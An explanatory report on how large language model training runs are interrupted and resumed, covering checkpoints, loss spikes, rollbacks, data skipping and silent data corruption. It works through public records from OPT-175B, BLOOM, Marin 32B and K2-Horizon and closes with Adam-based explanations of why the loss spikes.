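# Loss spikes, rollbacks and silent hardware faults in large model training: what they change and whether to log them

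## How a training run is interrupted and resumed

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a cluster of chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), processes a very large amount of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting how the text continues. A large run takes weeks or months and seldom finishes without interruption. Machines break, and the model's predictions can suddenly get worse, sometimes for a few minutes and sometimes permanently. Engineers stop the run and resume from a saved copy, perhaps with different settings or without some of the data. Occasionally, a faulty chip returns a wrong number without stopping the run.

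Loss spikes, rollbacks and silent hardware faults raise two questions for people who assess the safety of AI systems: whether these events change what the finished model has learned, and whether developers should keep a log of them that a safety auditor can read. Both answers depend on exactly what happens when a run stops and starts again.

### One training step

Training proceeds in steps. Each step begins with a batch, a set of passages from the training text, and updates the weights once. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, used batches of 33.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and its main stage of training took 450,000 steps.

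In the forward pass, the GPUs run the batch through the model with its current weights, which gives a probability for each possible next token at every position in the text. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Late in the first phase of the K2-Horizon run, the loss averaged 0.88, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 41% for the correct token. Giving equal probability to all 250,624 tokens in that model's vocabulary would produce a loss of 12.4.

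The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how strongly and in which direction the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer is the rule that then uses the gradients to compute new weights. Large runs often use an optimizer from the Adam family, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. These averages, called the optimizer state, help determine how far each weight moves. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster saving, describes a step as turning version N of the weights (M) and optimizer state (O) into version N+1. Each step therefore starts from the result of the one before, so a difference that enters at step 1,000 is part of the starting point of step 1,001.

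The GPUs split each batch and must combine their gradients before any of them can continue, so one failed machine can stop the whole job. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a single GPU failure may force a restart of the entire job. Foreman (2026) calculates in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* that if each machine fails about once a year, a job on 16,000 machines fails about 44 times a day.

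### What a checkpoint holds

The training software saves a checkpoint at intervals, because without one each of those failures would send the run back to its first step. An exact resume, in which the run continues as though nothing had happened, requires a checkpoint that contains everything the next step depends on, not only the weights. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes a checkpointing system built for the technology company ByteDance, lists the optimizer state, the state of the program that feeds in the data, the state of the random-number generator, the step number and the learning-rate schedule.

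If the optimizer state is missing, the running averages have to build up again from nothing, which can cause large spikes or noisy updates, according to *LLMTailor* (2026), another paper on checkpointing. The learning rate scales every update and usually follows a schedule, so the software has to know how far along the schedule the run is. The random-number state matters wherever training involves chance, for example if the software switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during a step.

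Recording the position in the data can be simple or complicated. For BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights from an open collaboration in 2022, the software shuffled the training passages into one global order and saved it to a file, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, so the position is little more than a place in a list. ByteDance's software collects passages of varying length in a buffer until they fill a batch, so the checkpoint should also include the partly filled buffer.

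Most of a checkpoint is optimizer state. BLOOM's weights took 329 GB in the 16-bit format that the GPUs used for computing, while a full checkpoint took 2.3 TB. The checkpoint was seven times as large because it stored 14 bytes per weight instead of two. The 16-bit weight takes two bytes, and a more precise copy of it and the optimizer's two running averages take four bytes each.

A checkpoint does not always contain the full state of a run. *Saving and Loading Models*, the official tutorial for PyTorch, the most common training library, shows how to save the weights, the optimizer state, the loss and the number of passes through the data so far, and leaves anything else to the user. Sometimes engineers drop part of the state on purpose. The K2-Horizon team began the second phase of its largest run without the saved optimizer state, keeping only the weights, and raised the learning rate gradually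 again over 1,000 steps. Runs also sometimes resume on a different number of machines. Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 cases in six months in which a pre-training job on ByteDance's platform had to split its checkpoint differently when it resumed. Even with a complete checkpoint, a resumed run may differ from an uninterrupted one in the last digits of its results, because large clusters do not always add numbers in the same order.

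Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a formula for the trade-off in how often to save. If each save takes time c and saves are t apart, saving takes up a share c/t of the run. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so with g GPUs that each fail at a rate λ, failures waste a further share gλt/2. The total is smallest at t = √(2c/(gλ)). For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 run, with 16,384 GPUs, a failure every three hours and saves of about 2.5 seconds, the formula gives one save every four minutes and a loss of about 2.1% of the training time.

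Slower saves lead to longer intervals between saves. On the Aurora supercomputer, Foreman measured a stall of 23.6 seconds for each save of a 20-billion-weight model. Asynchronous saving cut the stall to 5.4 seconds. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) describes this method as copying the state to the host machine's memory, then continuing training while the state is written to disk in the background.

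Storage also limits how many checkpoints can be kept. The K2-Horizon team saved one about every 250 steps but later deleted most of the older ones, keeping roughly one every 5,000 steps. The checkpoint from just before an incident may therefore be gone by the time someone wants to examine it.

### Restart, rollback, data skipping and silent corruption

A restart resumes the run from its latest checkpoint, usually after a crash. BLOOM's cluster of 384 GPUs had one or two GPU failures a week. The team saved a checkpoint every three hours, so each crash lost an average of an hour and a half of training, and backup machines took over while administrators replaced the broken part. A job can also fail without crashing. Foreman describes one that trained for 37 steps in May 2026 and then stopped producing output without reporting an error. After thirty minutes, a watchdog program killed it. Nothing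 identified the faulty machine, so the software replaced one blindly and restarted the job without human help.

A rollback resumes from a checkpoint earlier than the latest one, so it discards more training. The usual reason is a loss spike, a sudden jump of the training loss above its recent level. In the first phase of the K2-Horizon run, a spike began at step 84,114 and raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4. The loss was still above its old level when that attempt ended at step 84,547. The run then resumed from step 82,001 and passed through the same steps without trouble. The rollback discarded about 2,500 steps, or about 85 billion tokens.

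Problems other than loss spikes can also force a rollback. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a model with 120 billion weights, describes a run that had to resume from step 2,909 because an error during saving made the checkpoint at step 3,009 unreadable.

In data skipping, engineers leave out the batches around a spike when the run resumes. The standard example is PaLM, a Google model from 2022 with 540 billion weights. According to *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), Google's engineers went back to a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before the spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches. When they later fed the skipped data through the model again, no spike appeared. The spike therefore probably came from the combination of that text and the model's state at that moment, not from the text alone. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the Ling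 models, describes a gentler variant in which the software skips the affected update and mixes its data back into later batches at random, so the model still trains on all of it.

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes how the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, sorts hardware faults by outcome. A fault may not affect the program's output. The hardware may detect and correct the error, or detect it but be unable to correct it and raise an alarm. Only a wrong output that no check detects counts as SDC.

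*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a case at Meta. A service checked the size of each compressed file before unpacking it and skipped empty files. A faulty processor computed a size of zero for files that were not empty, so the service skipped those too, without reporting an error. The problem was noticed only when data was missing from later queries. In training, a wrong number may enter a gradient and then spread to the weights and the running averages. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) stresses that, unlike ordinary failures, such an error does not halt the run. The next step builds on the corrupted state.

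### Accepted trajectory and erased branches

A run that returns to an earlier checkpoint repeats some steps, so those steps have more than one history. In an invented example, a run of 2,000 steps saves a checkpoint every 250 steps. The loss spikes at step 1,100, and the engineers resume from the latest checkpoint, at step 1,000. The loss spikes at step 1,100 again. This time they go back to step 500, and the run finishes without further trouble.

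| Segment | Starts from | Steps computed | Part of the final model's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | New weights | 1 to 1,100 | 1 to 500 |
| Second | Checkpoint at step 1,000 | 1,001 to 1,100 | None |
| Third | Checkpoint at step 500 | 501 to 2,000 | 501 to 2,000 |

The accepted trajectory is the chain of segments that led to the final model. In this example, it consists of steps 1 to 500 of the first segment and the whole third segment. The other 700 steps that the cluster computed are erased branches. The cluster computed step 1,050 three times, and only the last version is in the accepted trajectory. Steps 501 to 1,000 of the first segment were still in the accepted trajectory after the first rewind, but the second rewind erased them. Whether a step belongs to the accepted trajectory is therefore settled only when the run ends.

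Something similar happened in the K2-Horizon run. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, worse than random guessing, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Across ten such resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within the next four steps. Only a rollback to step 196,000 stopped this recurring spike. More spikes followed slightly later, and near step 200,520 the run resumed more than forty times from a single checkpoint before a rollback to an earlier checkpoint got it past that point.

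Raw logs of a run like this contain the same step numbers several times, and a reader has to know which copy to use. *K2-V2* (2025), the predecessor of K2-Horizon, reconstructed its accepted trajectory, which it called the "clean" run, by joining the checkpoints from which the finished model descends. This is possible only if someone has recorded where each resume started. *Reversible Foundations* describes a mild case of the same problem, an overlap of a hundred steps between two logs, and gives the step numbers and the reason.

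### Intended changes, unintended changes and missing records

Engineers who restart a crashed job want the run to continue as if it had never stopped. When they intervene, by skipping data or lowering the learning rate before resuming, they want to change the run's course. Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate in this way for their OPT model, according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on batch sizes. *K2-Horizon* makes the same distinction between routine restarts and interventions. A silent fault also changes the run's course, but unintentionally.

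The mechanics of a rollback do not always show its purpose. The rollback in *Reversible Foundations* only worked around a broken file. The K2-Horizon monitor, a program that watches the loss, responds to a spike by going back to a recent checkpoint to try for a better outcome. In a log, this looks just like recovery from a crash, so a useful record of a resume would have to include the reason for it.

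Any of these events may go unrecorded for three different reasons, one of which is that nobody knows it happened. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) points out that silent data corruption may behave like harmless numerical noise, and such a fault gives engineers no reason to look for it. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the faults usually come from hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions, so a chip may pass a test and fail later. The faults that are noticed tend to be those that broke something. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs, described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), engineers traced 37 interruptions from bad numerics to seven machines, and finding a cause took from several hours to several days. A duty to report would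 have no effect on faults that no one has noticed, so recording them depends on better detection.

When a report doesn't mention interruptions, it can also mean that the company knows about them and the public does not. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, has a section on data and training that doesn't mention interruptions, bugs or faults. OpenAI's engineers had at least some of this information. In a talk on the model's pre-training, quoted at length in the annotated notes *GPT-4.5*, they described systems for distinguishing hardware faults, corruption and programming bugs. They also described a crash that happened once in every hundred or thousand steps, which they refused to dismiss even though it would have been easy to do so.

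Finally, a developer may publish the event without enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct it. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes published reports for showing what worked and leaving out the loss spikes and late-night debugging, but even reports that mention problems can lack detail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts 466 interruptions in 54 days, three of which needed significant manual intervention, but these totals don't show where any interruption fell on the loss curve. PaLM's spikes are better known than most, yet *COPUS* puts their number at roughly 20 and *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* at dozens. To retrace what happened to PaLM, an outsider would need the step at which each spike began, the checkpoint from which training resumed, and the exact batches the engineers skipped.

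## What public training records show

A few developers have published much of this information. Meta released an engineers' logbook with its OPT-175B model in 2022, and the BigScience collaboration kept public notes on BLOOM that year. The open laboratory Marin documented the training of a model with 32 billion weights in 2025, and K2-Horizon published logs for six models in 2026.

### OPT-175B

Meta trained OPT-175B, which has 175 billion weights, on 992 GPUs to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the model, the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, and the on-call engineers' logbook is 114 pages long. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) says the company published the logbook to help other researchers build on the work and to show how much computing power the model took and how much human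 work an unstable run requires. It also cites publication guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and governance guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, but doesn't mention auditors.

*OPT* (2022), by Zhang, Roller and colleagues, reports that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts during two months of the model's training. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines in all. From the difference between the two numbers, Zhang and colleagues estimate that hardware failures also caused 70 or more automatic restarts. This assumes about one replaced machine per restart, so the true number of automatic restarts could be lower if some manual restarts removed several machines at once. The published number of restarts is therefore partly an estimate,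 even though the run has a 114-page logbook.

The computation behind the final model would take about 33 days at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured. The run took 63 calendar days, or 56 by a figure Zhang has given elsewhere. The notes in *OPT-175B* therefore put the uptime between 51.7% and 58.9%. The remaining weeks presumably went to crashes, repairs and training that the engineers later discarded.

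The loss also diverged, meaning that it rose and did not come back down. The engineers could usually save the run by lowering the learning rate and resuming from an earlier checkpoint, which they chose using two measurements. The first was the loss scale, a large factor by which the software multiplied the loss before the backward pass and divided the gradients afterwards. OPT needed it because its weights were in a 16-bit format in which very small gradients round to zero. The software lowered the loss scale automatically when the gradients became too large for the format. During divergences it tended to collapse to zero, so the engineers looked for a checkpoint at which it was still at least 1. The second measurement was the size of the last layer's outputs, which had to shrink after the checkpoint instead of growing without limit. Because this measurement was taken after the checkpoint,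 the engineers chose which trajectory to keep partly by its outcome.

The team made other changes during the run. It had planned to raise the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it steadily to a tenth of its peak, but the published curve of the actual learning rate departs from this plan. Early on, the team lowered the gradient clipping limit, the overall length above which a gradient is shrunk, from 1.0 to 0.3. It briefly replaced the Adam-type optimizer with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which keeps no running average of squared gradients, but progress soon stalled and the team switched back. Resetting the loss scale helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. The team also moved to a newer version of its training library, which reduced the growth in the last layer.

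Zhang and colleagues write that the learning-rate changes had "clear effects on validation perplexity", a measure of how badly the model predicts text outside its training set. Their plot shows that the changes affected the course of the run, but it can't show whether they made the finished model better or worse, because nobody trained a second OPT-175B without them. Before the run began, the team had also tried to limit instability by leaving out parts of the Pile, a public text collection, because those parts tended to cause sudden jumps in the gradients of a model with 1.3 billion weights.

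The paper's account of training doesn't give the number of divergences or identify the checkpoints the team returned to, and it refers readers to the logbook for exact details. Meta AI later wrote that the logbook and notes could help newcomers to the field, which is probably their main value. They show what engineers tried under pressure, but they aren't controlled experiments.

### BLOOM-176B

BigScience's main run went much more smoothly, but only after a series of failures. Bekman and Foreman write in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (2024) that the collaboration first tried to train a 104-billion-weight model and never found a way to stop it from diverging early. They think the main obstacles were the 16-bit number format fp16 and training data with a lot of garbage in it.

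*Lessons learned*, the project's summary notes, lists what the team tried on these models. Halving the learning rate helped, but training still had a huge spike at step 11,500 and took about 2,000 steps to recover. More often, training never recovered from a spike, and some attempts diverged slowly without one. The notes recommend returning to the last checkpoint before the trouble and skipping the data in the unstable window, such as steps 8,401 to 8,800. Changing the seed usually only moved the problem elsewhere. Lengthening the learning-rate warm-up and changing the model's width-to-depth ratio did not work.

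The main run used bf16, a 16-bit format that covers a much wider range of magnitudes than fp16 but is less precise. It also used much cleaner data and an extra normalization layer, which rescales the vectors that represent each token before they enter the rest of the model. Bekman and Foreman write that these changes "made all the difference". The team also reduced the standard deviation of the random starting weights. According to *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, a chapter of the same online handbook, the library's default of 0.02 was far too large, and the 104-billion-weight model could not get past the first few thousand steps until the team noticed. For BLOOM, whose internal vectors have 14,336 entries, the team used √(1/(3 × 14,336)), or about 0.0048. The trial runs provide some evidence about the effects of individual changes, but the main run adopted all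 four together, so its stability doesn't show how much each contributed.

Training began on 11 March 2022 and finished its first pass through the data on 28 June, at step 85,376, according to *tr11 176B ML*, the project's page on the main run. The team continued because it still had computing time, and on 4 July it moved the run from 48 machines to 24. Bekman and Foreman describe the loss curve as close to perfect, with a single spike from which the loss recovered in 200 steps. The project's time estimates used 105 seconds per step at the full batch size of about 4.2 million tokens, so 200 steps would take about six hours.

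A training run can be interrupted many times and still have a smooth loss curve. With one or two GPU failures a week, BLOOM's run must have crashed between 15 and 30 times before the end of June. The count of one spike also comes from a description of the loss plot, which gives no threshold for what counts as a spike.

BigScience kept a fuller account. Its repository, *Research workshop on large language models*, refers to detailed chronicles of its experiments, and ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists chronicles for the trial runs as well as the main run. This is unusual because developers omit failed runs more often than anything else.

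### Marin 32B

BLOOM's extra normalization layer has its own weights, so, according to *Lessons learned*, a team can add it only at the start of training. Three years later, Marin added a different kind of normalization mid-run.

Marin, which began at Stanford University, trains its models in public. It logs and publishes the settings, code versions, datasets and measurements of its experiments, including those it abandoned. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a single researcher kept the 32-billion-weight model training on Google's TPU chips through the summer of 2025, while working mostly on other projects.

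Some changes had nothing to do with the loss. Marin's retrospective on the run records that at step 18,500 the team lost one of its four groups of chips and reduced the batch from 8,192 passages to 7,680, which could be split evenly among the remaining three. The team returned the batch to 8,192 at step 21,010, when the run moved to other hardware.

The loss spiked more often than it had in Marin's earlier model with eight billion weights. When the team posted the curve, some people replied that the model was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable. The team thought the spikes did no harm as long as the loss quickly returned to its earlier course, but it still tried to prevent them. At about step 56,400, it lowered the gradient clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2 because unusually large gradients often came before a spike. At about step 72,200, it added a limit on weight updates,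 which reduced any update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the average of the last 128 steps. It also made the software skip some unusually large updates. These measures may have made the spikes smaller but did not stop them. The team accidentally switched off the update limit from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, and it thinks this may have contributed to the worse trouble that followed.

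Near step 80,000 came what Marin's report from the time calls the "Bad Spike". The jump was tiny in absolute terms, but the loss settled at a higher level than before. The team did not know why. It tried several ways out from that point:

- It skipped the step at which the spike occurred, which did not help.
- It rebuilt the optimizer state from the last good checkpoint, a repair it called "necromancy". Training was stable for a few thousand steps and then spiked again.
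- It replaced the optimizer with a newer one called Muon. The loss looked better at first and then began to climb. The team had not tuned Muon for a model of this size, so the attempt says little about Muon in general.
- It added QK-norm, and the spikes disappeared.

In attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, the model compares a "query" vector for one token with "key" vectors for the others. Large vectors can produce extreme scores, so QK-norm rescales both kinds before the comparison. The team kept the weights from step 80,000 and the optimizer state, added the normalization, and gradually raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped because the existing weights had not been trained with the new layers, then recovered. Recovery took about 6.5 billion tokens according to the report from the time and about 10 billion according to the retrospective,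 a few hundred steps in either case. The next 80,000 steps had no spikes.

This is better evidence than OPT or BLOOM offers, because the attempts started from roughly the same point and differed in one main respect. However, each setup was tried only once, and the team also repeated the learning-rate warmup when it added QK-norm. The repeated warmup alone is unlikely to explain 80,000 stable steps.

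The largest erased branch in the Marin run was due to a data error, not instability. After step 160,000, the team began the final stage of training, lowering the learning rate and adding higher-quality data. It completed all 32,000 steps of this stage, about 1.07 trillion tokens, before abandoning the result because the data mistakenly included test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Marin had already corrected the data preparation program, but a cached copy of the data on the cluster still contained the questions.

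The same branch had a second problem near step 190,000, when the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there while the validation loss did not change. Someone who saw only the training loss might have mistaken this for another Bad Spike. The team concluded that the data had shifted and traced the shift to its shuffling method. For a dataset with N items, the software placed item (a × x + b) mod N at position x, where a and N have no common factor. This uses every item exactly once, but if a is very small or very large, items that were close together in the original files stay close together in training. The team restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and different mathematics data. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%, although the two versions also differed in other data.

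Marin's record includes the step numbers, most of the reasons and the discarded attempts, but no definition of a spike or count of how many occurred.

### K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* supplies both. For each step t, the team takes the training loss y and its rolling median m over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run, or 11,000 steps for a run of 1.1 million. It also takes the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between the losses in the window and the rolling median. The score is

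z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. A few extreme losses hardly move a median, so earlier spikes do not distort the baseline much. A spike episode begins when z rises above 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

This test is sensitive. In one example from the largest model, which has 375 billion weights, the loss rose from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a z of about 15. At that noise level, a loss of about 0.95 would count as a spike.

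The program that watches the run uses a much cruder test. Every 30 minutes, it reads the last 35 minutes of losses and looks for ten consecutive steps with losses above 0.97, including at least one above 1.2. If it finds them, it resumes the run from the last regular checkpoint at or before the first of those steps. A looser test over five steps only alerts the engineers. The one-step jump to 1.07 therefore counts as an episode in the statistics but would not have interrupted training. The thresholds are fixed loss values that engineers must adjust when the normal level changes. In the second phase of the run, which used different data, the loss averaged about 0.98 even at the end, so a limit of 0.97 would have been nearly useless there.

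The run of the 375-billion-weight model had 40 rollbacks, which the team defines as resumes that go back more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints. Of these, 29 were in the first phase and 11 in the second, and the deepest went back 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens. A spike episode preceded 35 of the 40. In the first phase, 184 of 267 episodes (69%) were on erased branches, compared with 38 of 109 (35%) in the second. The other 154 episodes were on the accepted trajectory, so the finished model trained through them. Most were short. Half of those in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer, although the largest reached a z of about 950.

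The 69% figure counts a spike again every time the run repeats the same steps, so it measures how often training failed, and the number of separate problems must be smaller. If most of the forty-odd resumes near step 200,520 ended in a spike, spikes there make up about a fifth of the 184 erased episodes.

The recurring spike near step 199,538 depended on more than the step number. Training passed that point without a spike after the rollback to step 196,000 and again in four later resumes. Those resumes started from step 199,500, as the failed attempts had, but they presumably used a new checkpoint saved there after the rollback. If so, two checkpoints labelled 199,500 led to very different results, and a log that recorded only step numbers would not distinguish them.

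The loss spiked again near steps 199,860 and 199,900 before the run got stuck near step 200,520, and the team had to roll back to step 200,000 to get past that point. The monitoring program can resume from the same checkpoint any number of times. The team chose this so that repeated failures would draw an engineer's attention and the engineer could decide how far to go back. However, if each attempt had to wait for the next half-hourly check, forty attempts could take up to twenty hours.

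Earlier warning would have been difficult. The team tested whether the size of the gradient predicts a spike and found a clear signal only in the ten steps before one. In the first phase, each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the gradient's size during those steps went with 1.9 times the odds of a spike. Gradients from 11 to 100 steps before a spike added nothing measurable to the prediction. The team notes that the late rise may already be part of the spike. Marin's engineers had also seen large gradients before their spikes, but they judged this from plots, and K2-Horizon's result suggests that such a signal comes too late to help much.

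The team applied the same definition to all six models, so this is the best public comparison between runs. In the table, 36B-A4B and 375B use only part of their weights for each token.

| Model | Steps | Spike episodes, accepted trajectory | Spike episodes, erased branches | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
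| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36B-A4B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

The largest model was the least stable, but size does not explain the rest of the table. The 7B model had 43 rollbacks, more than three times as many as the 32B model. Both trained on the same batches in the same order, so the text alone cannot explain the difference. The 7B model's deepest rollback discarded about 441 billion tokens, three times as many as the deepest one in the 375B run. The two rollbacks wasted roughly the same amount of computation because the 375B model uses more than three times as many weights per token.

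Spike counts and rollback counts also measure different things. The 3.7B model had 225 spike episodes on its accepted trajectory but only one rollback, so nearly all its spikes must have passed without anyone going back more than one checkpoint. The 32B model had 13 rollbacks but only five spike episodes on erased branches, so at least eight rollbacks discarded no detected spike. Those rollbacks must have had another cause, such as a hardware problem or a damaged checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* focuses on the largest model and doesn't explain them.

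In K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes fell in the first 40% of training. In the K2-Horizon runs that kept the learning rate at its peak, between 43% and 67% did, and the team suspects that the constant learning rate is the reason. In the 0.9B run, where the learning rate fell gradually, the share was 91%.

After these runs, the 375B model went through another 57,000 steps of mid-training, on longer passages and more carefully chosen data. The team describes this stage as much calmer, with 30 restarts, three rollbacks and 12 spike episodes. Ten of the 12 spikes barely crossed the threshold, and the longest rollback went back only 1,249 steps. But three rollbacks in 57,000 steps is 5.3 per 100,000, slightly above the rate in the second phase. These few events are better evidence that the interruptions became milder than that they became rarer.

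A record based on training loss can miss large changes in the model. During the mid-training of the 3.7B model, scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, dropped by about 28 percentage points, and GSM8K scores dropped by about 15, with no matching loss spike. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. The monitoring program reads only the training loss, so it could not detect these drops.

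### What the records have in common

In all four projects, engineers changed the run while it was under way, and they usually could not tell which change had helped. They were trying to finish a model, and a second run of this size to isolate one change would have been too expensive. Marin's attempts from a single point and K2-Horizon's replays come closest to experiments, but engineers ran both because something had gone wrong. For an earlier K2 model, the developers released checkpoints from two major spikes along with normal ones from the same stage, according to the model card, *K2 Spike 2*.

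Spike counts are not comparable between teams because teams detect spikes differently. BLOOM had one spike, judged from a plot, while K2-Horizon's 0.9B model had 65 on its accepted trajectory under a sensitive detector, and its developers still call that run stable. Short statements about stability are therefore also hard to interpret. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states in its abstract that three models, the largest with 400 billion weights, completed training "with zero loss spikes". The abstract gives no threshold and does not specify whether the count includes spikes on erased branches. A team that discarded every branch with a spike could truthfully say the same of its accepted trajectory. Nothing suggests that Arcee did this, but ruling it out would require the losses from every branch.

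The four records also come from developers who chose to be open, so they may not be typical. *K2-Horizon* notes that companies that release a model's weights rarely release its intermediate states or the decisions behind it. Outsiders have much less information about the strongest closed models. Neither the system card for GPT-4.5 nor the engineers' talk about it provides a dated list of events. Meta's disclosures became less detailed as its models grew, from a full logbook for OPT-175B to totals for Llama 3.

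## Why the loss spikes

Engineers often had to respond to these spikes without knowing their cause. Researchers have proposed that the optimizer, the shape of the loss, the model's design, rounding errors and the training text can each cause spikes. Faulty hardware can also cause them. Most of the controlled evidence comes from models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than K2-Horizon's largest model.

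### The optimizer's slow average

In the formulas for Adam, m is the running average of past gradients and v the running average of their squares. At each step, Adam combines both with the new gradient g:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam then subtracts ηm/(√v + ε) from the weight, where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (It also corrects both averages early in training, when they contain few gradients.) Dividing by √v keeps the updates at a roughly constant size. If all gradients became ten times larger and stayed that way, m and √v would both end up ten times larger, so the updates would return to their original size.

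Until both averages have caught up, however, the updates can be far too large. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ determine how long that takes. β₁ is usually 0.9, so m mostly reflects the last ten or so steps. β₂ defaults to 0.999, which makes v an average over roughly the last thousand steps. If β₂ is 0.95, v covers about twenty steps.

Suppose the gradient for one weight has been 1 for a long time, so m and v are both 1. It then jumps to 10 and stays there for ten steps.

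| After ten steps | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| m (β₁ = 0.9) | 6.86 | 6.86 |
| v | 1.99 | 40.7 |
| √v | 1.41 | 6.38 |
| Update, compared with normal | 4.9 times | 1.1 times |

With the slower average, the weight moves almost five times as far per step as it did before the jump. The example assumes the gradient keeps the same sign. If it alternated between 10 and −10, m and the updates would stay small.

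*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Adam can produce the whole sequence, including the jump in the gradient, without an outside cause. As the model learns, the gradients in some layers shrink. Their running average of squares, v, shrinks too, so a gradient of a given size produces a larger update. Eventually the updates overshoot and the gradients begin to grow. At first v keeps falling, because each new square has a weight of only 0.001 and is still small compared with the older ones. The updates overshoot further until the gradients are large enough to push v up again. Then the updates shrink and the loss recovers.

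Bai and colleagues first showed this with a single weight θ and the loss ½θ². With β₂ at 0.99, the loss fell steadily until a spike began at step 782, and v did not start to rise until step 845. With β₁ at 0.6 and β₂ at 0.5, the loss oscillated slightly but never spiked. They then trained a language model with 187 million weights on 100 billion tokens. Its loss spiked several times at the default β₂ of 0.999 and fewer times at lower values.

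Their proof covers only the problem with one weight, and their experiments stop below 200 million weights. In a larger run, Marin's engineers found that unusually large updates always came before a loss spike, as this explanation predicts, but limiting the size of updates did not stop the spikes. Many large runs already use a β₂ of 0.95 or lower, and some of them still have spikes. A slow v is therefore a well-supported cause, but it can't be the only one.

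Changing the settings during a run can also make updates too large. *COPUS* reports spikes when its software increased the batch size and learning rate together. The paper attributes the spikes to v, which still reflects the gradients from before the change. The higher learning rate seems a better explanation. A larger batch averages out more noise and usually makes gradients smaller, so an outdated v would be too large and make the updates smaller.

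### Steps too large for the curvature

Whether an update overshoots depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as a weight moves. If the loss is ½λθ², the curvature is λ and the gradient is λθ. Plain gradient descent, which has no running averages, multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate, so training is stable only while ηλ stays below 2. When ηλ is 1.5, each step jumps past the minimum at zero but lands half as far away on the other side, so the weight still converges. At 2.5, each step lands 1.5 times as far away, and after ten steps the weight is 58 times as far from the minimum as at the start.

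With Adam, η/√v replaces η, and averaging the gradients raises the limit by a factor of (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 19 when β₁ is 0.9. In the one-weight problem, λ is 1, so training should become unstable when η/√v reaches 38. Bai and colleagues tried a range of learning rates, and the spikes began at almost exactly that value each time.

A run can cross the limit because it reaches a region where the loss curves more sharply, or because v shrinks. Earlier explanations focused on sharper curvature. Bai and colleagues' example uses the loss ½θ², which has the same curvature everywhere, so it shows that a shrinking v is enough. They expect both effects to contribute in large models but have not been able to separate them.

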